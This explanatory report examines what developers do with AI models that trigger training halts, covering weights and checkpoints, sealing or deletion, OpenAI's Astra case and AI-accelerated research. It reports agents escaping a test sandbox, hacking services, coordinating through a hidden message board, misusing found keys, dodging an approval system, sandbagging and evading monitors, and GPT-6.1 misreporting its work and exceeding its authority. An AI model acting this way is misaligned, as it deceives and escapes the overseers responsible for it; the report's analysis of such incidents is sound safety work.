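# What happens to an AI model that has triggered a training halt

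## Models, weights and what a training halt leaves undecided

A training halt is a stop to some or all training of more capable AI models. A company may impose one on itself, or governments may order it, once a model reaches a trigger, which is a capability level or test result that a policy, law or agreement named beforehand. The halt applies to later models, but the model that reached the trigger already exists as a file on its developer's computers. Somebody has to decide whether the developer may keep using it, give others access to it, lock it away or delete it. That decision is the model's disposition. It became a practical matter in August 2026, when OpenAI, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), paused part of its training but continued some work on Astra, one of the models that led to the pause.

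### What training produces

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code for using them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes weights as values that the model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. During training, the computer runs the model on a batch of data, measures how far the outputs fall from what the developer wants, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Developers usually begin with a long stretch of general text prediction (pre-training), followed by a shorter phase that teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks (post-training). Running the trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

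Training runs are long and hardware fails, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it. A run that stops four fifths of the way through leaves a working model, probably somewhat weaker than the planned one, which the developer can still post-train. This is one reason an order to "stop training" is less definite than it sounds. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that an authority may or may not have. They argue that once a dangerous system exists, the rules have to address inference, and measures aimed at training matter less.

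A halt also leaves the company's computing power in place. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips on which AI runs) to train, and only a few to run. The very largest models need more than a few to run. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 for its Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. At 64 chips a copy, a cluster of 100,000 chips left idle by a halt could run about 1,500 copies at once, each working on many requests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centers hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. A halt that covers only training may therefore leave a company with more capacity to run its newest model than it had before.

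### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows from Epoch AI's data that the most expensive single training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Such runs account for less than half of what developers spend on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, a broader category, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

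Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot published all of them in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download, which fits on an ordinary external drive. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note written as the weights came out, Willison (2026) counted seven providers already offering the model. Storage is also cheap. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for showing publicly that a company still holds its old models, estimates that keeping one costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backups.

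Barnett concludes from this that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is, and that it is therefore better never to train such a model. That may well be good advice for governments planning ahead, but it comes too late for a model whose abilities were discovered in tests after training. Barnett's argument also uses the strictest standard of proof, the one a suspicious rival would demand. A domestic regulator might accept less, and deleting copies still leaves fewer for a thief to steal.

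### The possible dispositions

Company policies tend to be more specific about the next model than the current one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt deployment separately from commitments to halt development. A company can stop development without withdrawing any models, or withhold a model from the public while continuing to build. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for halting further development of a model that reaches "Critical", the higher of its two danger thresholds, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Such a model also needs extra protection during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework has no instruction on whether to keep, seal or delete the weights.

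The options run roughly as follows.

- Unrestricted internal use leaves the company free to run the model for any purpose, including the design of its successors. It preserves the model's full value to the developer. It also carries the greatest risk of defeating the halt, because a model that can automate AI research can speed up progress through inference alone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this kind of use, adds the danger of a model that schemes undetected while its research work brings it more access and more resources.
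- Internal use for listed purposes confines staff to, say, safety research, testing and security repairs. What the model can teach its makers survives. The trouble is at the edges of the list, since a technique that makes a model more dependable often makes it more useful too, and outsiders see little of what goes on inside a company.
- Restricted deployment gives access to selected users or for selected purposes; NTIA mentions vetted researchers as an example. Some of the public benefit survives, at the price of a wider circle of people who might misuse the model, share their access or collect its outputs.
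- Full deployment opens the model to everyone, either as a paid service or by publishing the weights. It preserves the most benefit and exposes the model to the most misuse. A company can still cut off a service, whereas nobody can recall published weights.
- Sealing in place means that the developer keeps the weights, encrypted or offline, and does not run them. Evidence and future value survive at trivial cost. What remains is the risk of theft, and the risk that the same company later changes its mind.
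- Escrow hands the weights to a custodian, who releases or runs them only under agreed conditions. This takes the decision out of the developer's hands, provided the developer gives up its own copies. Otherwise escrow just creates one more copy to guard, which is why *Proof of retention* rates sealing in place as the safer arrangement.
- Destruction removes the risk from every copy it reaches, and with it the chance to study what went wrong. It does nothing about copies nobody knew of, or about the developer's ability to train the model again.

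Whether a model is on sale does not reliably show which of these applies. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a model may only ever be used inside the company that made it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their release.

Few people have argued for destroying a model's weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom grants that there are good reasons to keep old models, since researchers need them for comparison, users miss them, and the models might conceivably have welfare that deletion would harm. But if a company discovers, months after release, that a model is extremely capable at building biological weapons, Haggstrom argues that keeping the weights may be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. As a compromise, a reader suggested holding the weights in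 an offline, high-security facility, letting safety researchers examine them there for a time, and setting a date for permanent deletion.

Sealing a model keeps the choices open longest, since a custodian can later unseal the model or destroy it. Publishing the weights can't be undone, and neither can destroying every copy. That is a reason to start by sealing the model or tightly limiting its internal use while evidence about it is still coming in, if security is good enough.

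### What a rule has to cover

To be effective, an order to delete or seal "the model" has to cover more than one file, because in practice a developer holds several things from which it could get the same capability back.

The final weights are the most obvious thing for a rule to cover. There are copies on the servers that run the model, in backups, and with any outside partner that hosts it. Training also leaves many earlier checkpoints, and a late one may differ from the finished model by only a few days' computing. A rule that omits checkpoints could therefore leave out a model almost as capable as the final one.

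Derived models are those that a developer makes from another model, by further training or by training on its outputs (distillation). NTIA notes that fine-tuning a model on new data, storing its weights at lower precision, trimming it or merging it with others takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. The released model can also be the derived one. Moonshot first trained nine specialist models and then distilled them into the Kimi K3 that it released, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes. An order naming only the released model would not cover those nine. OpenAI exempts most derived models from extra safety measures if the original model stayed below its lower, "High" threshold. That is sensible, but if the original was above the threshold, a rule needs to treat the derived model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

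Stored outputs are easier to overlook because they look like ordinary text, but they are also training data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, in order to distill it. MiniMax did this from outside, and the developer of a halted model may hold far more, including logs of internal use, worked solutions, and synthetic data generated for the next training run. If a rule lets the developer train on that archive later, part of the halted model's ability passes to its successor even if the halted model itself stays sealed.

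The last item is the training recipe, which is the code, the data mixture, the settings and the knowledge of which ideas worked. If only a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went on final runs, most of the money bought knowledge, and whoever has that knowledge can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Denain and Wu are cautious about this inference. Companies that learn from the leaders should be able to skip much of the experimenting and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which spent 22.6% on them, fits that prediction, but Z.ai, another Chinese company, spent 12.3% and hardly does, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The inference is much safer for the original developer, which already has its own notes.

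The recipe also gets cheaper to follow. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If price follows computing power, a model that costs $300 million to train today would cost between $5 million and $100 million to reproduce in a year's time. Deleting a model's weights therefore delays its reproduction, and the delay is shorter if research continues. Barnett and colleagues accordingly list the security of algorithmic secrets beside the security of weights. A deletion order cannot remove the part of the recipe that staff remember, so a rule can at most forbid them to use it.

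### Dangerous capability and misaligned behaviour

Some triggers concern what a model can do. For example, a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Other triggers would concern how a model behaves, such as deceiving its developers, evading monitoring or acting outside its authority. A model can set off one kind of trigger without the other. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for harm by a malicious user and harm by a misaligned model, and the same distinction is relevant to deciding what to do with a model after a halt.

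If a model is very good at breaking into computers and does what its users ask, the danger depends mostly on who those users are. Releasing it only to people who repair software could do good. The main worry is that someone will steal the weights. Destroying the model would take a tool from defenders while other developers approach the same level. An earlier checkpoint that tests below the threshold may be fit for ordinary use.

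Choosing users carefully achieves much less with a misaligned model, because the harm starts with the model's own actions. Internal use may be the worst option, even though it looks cautious, because it puts the model close to the company's source code, its monitoring systems and the training of successor models. Yet safety researchers most need to study this kind of model, and its checkpoints may show when the behaviour began. This favours sealing the weights, since they take no actions in storage, and occasionally running the model in an isolated, closely monitored environment. An earlier checkpoint is not a safe substitute until someone has established that the fault developed after it was saved.

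The ability to automate AI research fits neither description well. It is a capability, but the hazard comes from authorised staff using an obedient model for their normal work, so keeping outsiders away from the model hardly helps. The limits that matter are on internal use, and a developer will find those the hardest to accept. OpenAI sets its Critical level for this capability at a superhuman research agent, or at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Its framework prescribes the same halt on further development at this threshold as for biological weapons and hacking.

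The two kinds of trigger also call for different evidence before a restriction is relaxed. If the trigger was a dangerous capability, the developer can test whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. Tests for misaligned behaviour are less reliable, because a model may behave differently when it is being evaluated. A run of good results after the trigger is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a restriction that can be relaxed only on the basis of such results may have to last much longer.

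## OpenAI's Astra models: a partial halt, a release and a shelved successor

The closest thing so far to a training halt triggered by a particular model happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company imposed the halt on itself, limited it to part of its training and lifted most of it within weeks. It released Astra, the model that prompted the halt, 27 days after announcing that Astra might have reached the highest danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. At the end of September, the company withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable but behaved worse.

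### The Hugging Face incident

The events began in July with OpenAI models other than Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards for the test. In early August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about.

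OpenAI first restricted the use of models it already had. According to its report of 18 August, it paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this phase of training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The attempts are themselves inference, often with tools, so restricting inference can also stop this kind of training.

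*Path to Astra* places the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates it to July. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's hacking ability on 6 August. The pause that made the headlines therefore began before Astra had triggered anything, although it did stop some of Astra's training. The test results on Astra then led to restrictions on work with Astra itself.

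### What OpenAI's policy required

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before release.

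A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity through its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or at planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The order to "halt further development" then holds only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, this is a weak condition, because a company can specify a standard quickly. The framework also has a more demanding condition, that OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. No outsider has a vote on whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges them, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

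None of these clauses forbids OpenAI from using the model. The relevant part of the framework has "internal use" in its heading, but its text covers safeguards during development. The clearest rule on internal use applies at High, the level below Critical, where OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before it deploys a system with strong cyber capability internally on a large scale. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, it still described a revision as future work.

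On 7 August, OpenAI announced new controls for Astra "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". It paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet those controls, but did not halt the model's development altogether. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Axios article that broke the news, described development as slowing until the right safeguards were in place.

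This can reasonably be defended, since the finding was provisional and the list of controls could itself count as the specification that the framework requires. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release. Its large reinforcement learning run had resumed four days earlier. So there was no day on which OpenAI had both publicly confirmed Astra as Critical and stopped its main line of development. The company probably kept to the letter of its policy, but it had also written that policy, set the standard that the policy left undefined, and decided when it had met that standard.

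### What stopped and what continued

The restrictions differed in what they covered and how long they lasted.

| Activity | What OpenAI did | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Paused them right after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Paused it for two weeks | Before 18 August |
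| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Kept it on hold | 28 August |
| Work with Astra that fell below the new security bar | Paused it from 7 August | As each workload moved to a secure environment; many had not moved by 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

Meanwhile OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, partly to collect evidence about how the models behaved. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Forlini. So did any training and evaluation of Astra that met the new requirements. *Path to Astra* describes the larger runs that OpenAI held back longest as being for future versions of Astra. The heaviest restriction therefore fell on Astra's successors while the existing model moved towards release.

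The new security requirements were mostly about isolation. Any workload that executed model-written code had to run in a stronger sandbox, a closed environment from which the code should not be able to reach anything outside. OpenAI also separated risky workloads from the internet, so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to get out. It removed shared services that an intruder might exploit and cut back standing access rights. Astra and the company's specialised cyber models had to meet the strictest version of these requirements.

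OpenAI could not move everything to the new environments at once, so it moved safety and alignment workloads first. This is the closest the case comes to an exemption for safety research, though other research was delayed rather than permanently excluded. The report doesn't list what counted as safety work, and safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Still, the order was sensible for a model under suspicion, because when only some work can go ahead safely, the work that shows whether the rest is safe should come first.

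OpenAI also encrypted Astra's weights and tightened access to them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this protection as covering Astra's checkpoints, which an order about "the model" can leave out. Encryption mainly protects against theft. Someone who copies an encrypted file without the key can't run the model, but staff who are authorised to run it can do as much with it as before.

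For staff, the relevant control was monitoring. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work, internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run that used tools. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, the reasoning available to them and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

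That can add up to an hour. This is a long time to run an agent that can build a chain of exploits without help, and the isolation has to contain it throughout.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, 100 chips running Astra need about 20 more to monitor them. This would not do much to limit the scale of internal use. The cluster of 100,000 idle chips from the previous section could run about 1,500 copies of a very large model without monitoring, or about 1,300 with it.

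Staff also used Astra as a coding agent before its release. According to the system card, each Astra model first had to pass alignment tests that could block its internal use, and then went through a period of restricted deployment before it became more widely available inside the company. The card's three-paragraph section on internal deployment omits the dates of the restricted period, the number of users and what they built. The controls that OpenAI described all govern how staff may run Astra, not what they may use it for, so an engineer with a compliant environment could apparently have used Astra to work on the next model while the largest training run was halted.

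In another case, OpenAI went further and paused all internal deployment of an unreleased model, according to its account of models that work for long periods. The model had found blind spots in an approval system and got around it by taking steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sequences of actions. So stopping internal use is a practical option for a developer, at least for a while.

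### The conditions of release

*Path to Astra* contains the evidence for the Critical finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test's contents might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

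OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, it went first to selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives vetted users wider access for defensive security work. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days.

Access to the strongest cyber functions was separate and much more limited. Only a small group of testers could use them at first, and members of a tier called Daybreak Blue were to get access later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that for everyone else, Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits.

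This restricts the deployment of a capability rather than of a model. Ordinary users and trusted testers have access to much the same underlying abilities, but safeguards limit what ordinary users can do with them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters, and made the model more cautious with accounts that it considered risky. On tests built to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve for the filters to catch.

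OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers. If the monitor flags an action by Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios, it also conceded that the cyber limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that the abilities useful for such repairs could also make attackers more effective if there were no safeguards.

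Besides misuse by malicious users, OpenAI had to address a second danger, that Astra might act against instructions on its own. The evidence on this is mixed.

Astra did well in tests of its behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test with the tempting targets related to Astra's training, and to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. That caution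 is justified, especially because Astra can often tell when it is being tested.

Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to do badly on tests on purpose, it did so undetected, and when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past the internal monitors. OpenAI says these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade detection, and that Astra still seems unable to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would have to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by looking more at activity inside the model.

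This weakness matters for internal use because OpenAI relied on isolation, good behaviour and monitoring to justify continuing to run a Critical model, and that same model made one of the three less dependable.

### Was the pause late, or too small?

The news site Transformer interpreted the system card as describing a model with dangerous hacking skills that researchers can neither understand nor confidently control. On that view, OpenAI should not have released Astra when it did. Others had doubts about the pause. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely monitoring logs of agents' actions is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had gone months without noticing its agents' message board. When it presented its new protocols on 18 August, it had still not published a full technical account of the hack, so outsiders had little basis for judging the protocols.

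The charge that OpenAI acted late seems fair when applied to the incident. OpenAI tightened its research environments after models had broken out of them, and it admitted to gaps in its monitoring. It moved faster with Astra, announcing the finding a day after reaching it and immediately applying monitoring to all of the model's tool use.

Whether the pause was too small depends on what it was for. OpenAI said it aimed to bring its security and its evidence of alignment up to the level of its models, and for that purpose it makes sense to stop whatever isn't yet secure and continue the rest. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Pachocki wanted to be "extremely confident" that the company understood the range of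 its models' abilities before training more capable ones. OpenAI also wrote of the measures' great cost and of delays to frontier research, and experts estimated the computing bill for investigating the hack alone at $4 million to $15 million.

The same measures would look weak if the aim had been to slow progress towards more capable models. The large run resumed within three weeks of the 7 August announcement, smaller runs continued throughout, and staff had a stronger coding agent at the end of the period than at the start. It is hard to say how much time, if any, the industry gained.

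Competition is an obvious reason for a company to keep a pause short. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on. OpenAI's framework has a milder clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival. Pachocki called for tools to coordinate slowdowns between companies and countries.

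No such tools existed in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The public learned of the two-week pause only after it ended. Anthropic similarly disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

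### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI announced a second pause in training its latest models. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI set no date for resuming training. According to AsiaOne, it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again.

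OpenAI found new uses for GPT-6 Astra during the pause on training new models. On 29 September, four days into the pause, it added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. This meant Astra would be used more autonomously than before.

In between, on 28 September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October, and that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was also more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It was more likely to exceed its authority too, going ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain,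 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

GPT-6 Astra had a dangerous ability but, as far as OpenAI could tell, behaved well, so OpenAI sold it and restricted access to that ability. It shelved GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour, which careful selection of customers would not have fixed. The two decisions fit the distinction between capability and misalignment as grounds for restricting a model. OpenAI also deserves some credit for giving up a product within weeks of its launch date, when both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

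What happened to the weights is much less clear. News outlets disagreed on whether the decision was final. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and turned to the safety of future models that it expects to be even more capable. A delay implies that someone is still working on the model, whereas scrapping the release only means that customers won't get it, and OpenAI could still use it internally in any way.

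*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as wanting development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". That principle would justify taking GPT-6.1 away from OpenAI's own engineers. A coding agent that misreports what it has done is, if anything, more dangerous inside the company than on a customer's laptop. But Jain's statement doesn't establish whether OpenAI withdrew the model internally.

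The only indication of later use comes from a short online note, Davis (2026), *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. According to Davis, OpenAI would investigate the model's failures, strengthen its monitoring, and use the same base model, the product of pre-training, for further research. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and only a sentence long. If it is right, OpenAI gave up one finished version but kept the base model, which was the expensive part.

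The September reports also do not say what part GPT-6.1 would play in the future models that OpenAI turned to instead. If OpenAI makes a later model by training GPT-6.1 further to correct its faults, sealing GPT-6.1's weights would prevent that. If OpenAI starts again from a shared base model, sealing GPT-6.1 would make no difference unless the order also covered the base model. GPT-6.1 could also help to make a successor that is not built from its weights, by writing code, grading answers or producing training data. An outsider would find this use the hardest to detect. It would not be new, since OpenAI had already given other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios.

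## Anthropic's waiting period and how internal use speeds development

A halt that covers only training still lets the developer use its newest model to help build the next one. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a short version as an experiment. A waiting period is nearly the reverse of a training halt, because it restricts use of the newest model but lets training continue.

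### What a company can do without a large training run

Suppose a six-month halt begins the day a model finishes training, and a researcher at the company suspects that a small change in how models handle long documents would make training more efficient. Writing and debugging the code by hand might take a week. The new model can do it in an afternoon, along with ten variations that nobody would otherwise have had time to try.

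The researcher then has to find out which variations work. The model can start training runs on models far smaller than any the halt would cover, fix the runs that crash and tabulate the results. Researchers can compare results across several small sizes to project whether an improvement will still work at full size. These projections are sometimes wrong, which limits how much a company can learn during a halt.

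Most ideas fail, but the gains from the good ones compound. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic has called these good ideas "compute multipliers" because they get more ability out of the same computing power. Ten improvements of 7% each would nearly double the value of the next training run.

The model can also produce training data for its successor. It can write problems that have checkable answers, solve them, and discard the solutions that fail. It can also build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sees this as one of the biggest weaknesses of a pause. Its *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies might generate data during the pause and save it for later. The risk remains even under a strict pause, in which companies must spend all their computing power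 on serving outside customers, because a company could pay a customer to generate the data, or keep records of customers' use and train on them afterwards. The group would forbid both.

When the halt ends, the company starts its delayed run with better algorithms, better code and more data. Most of the gains come only then, because a training method discovered in March doesn't improve a model that finished training in January. Some gains come sooner. For example, if engineers find a way to run the existing model with less compute, they can run more copies of it the same day.

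An outsider who tracks only the company's best model might conclude that the halt is working, then see an unusually large jump in ability when training resumes. The jump would itself be a safety problem, because testers would have had no chance to examine the levels of ability in between, and a model could far exceed a danger threshold before anyone tested it.

### How much of AI research is already automated

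Fudan University, summarising a document from Anthropic, reports that as of May 2026 Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024. This doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research, because AI-written code is often long-winded and engineers now ask for tools and tests that they would never have bothered to write by hand.

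The rate at which models improve is a better measure but harder to get. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

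METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is a central estimate with wide uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

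Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace, though he concedes that someone could argue for it from the public models alone. If he is right, a company's public models are a poor guide to how fast it is moving, during a halt or at any other time.

Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it access to models and free usage (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). So there is no obvious reason to distrust METR's conclusion, but the public evidence for it is weaker than what its researchers saw.

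Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains that if progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. A model's ability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used in training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a twofold speed-up needs four times the labour and a threefold speed-up needs nine times.

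Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra allows for this and estimates about ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times. Their estimate is close to Cotra's but adds only a little support, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could be leading research there by mid-2027.

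According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up development. It is met when progress is running, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's earlier models, as of 15 July, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risks were low.

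A halt triggered by evidence that a model has sped up research would come late. By the time anyone can show the speedup, the model has been doing research for months, and its contributions are already part of the next training recipe. Better tests could give earlier warning, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

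### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a possible law for the companies that build the most capable models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI improves itself and pace the development of frontier models. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

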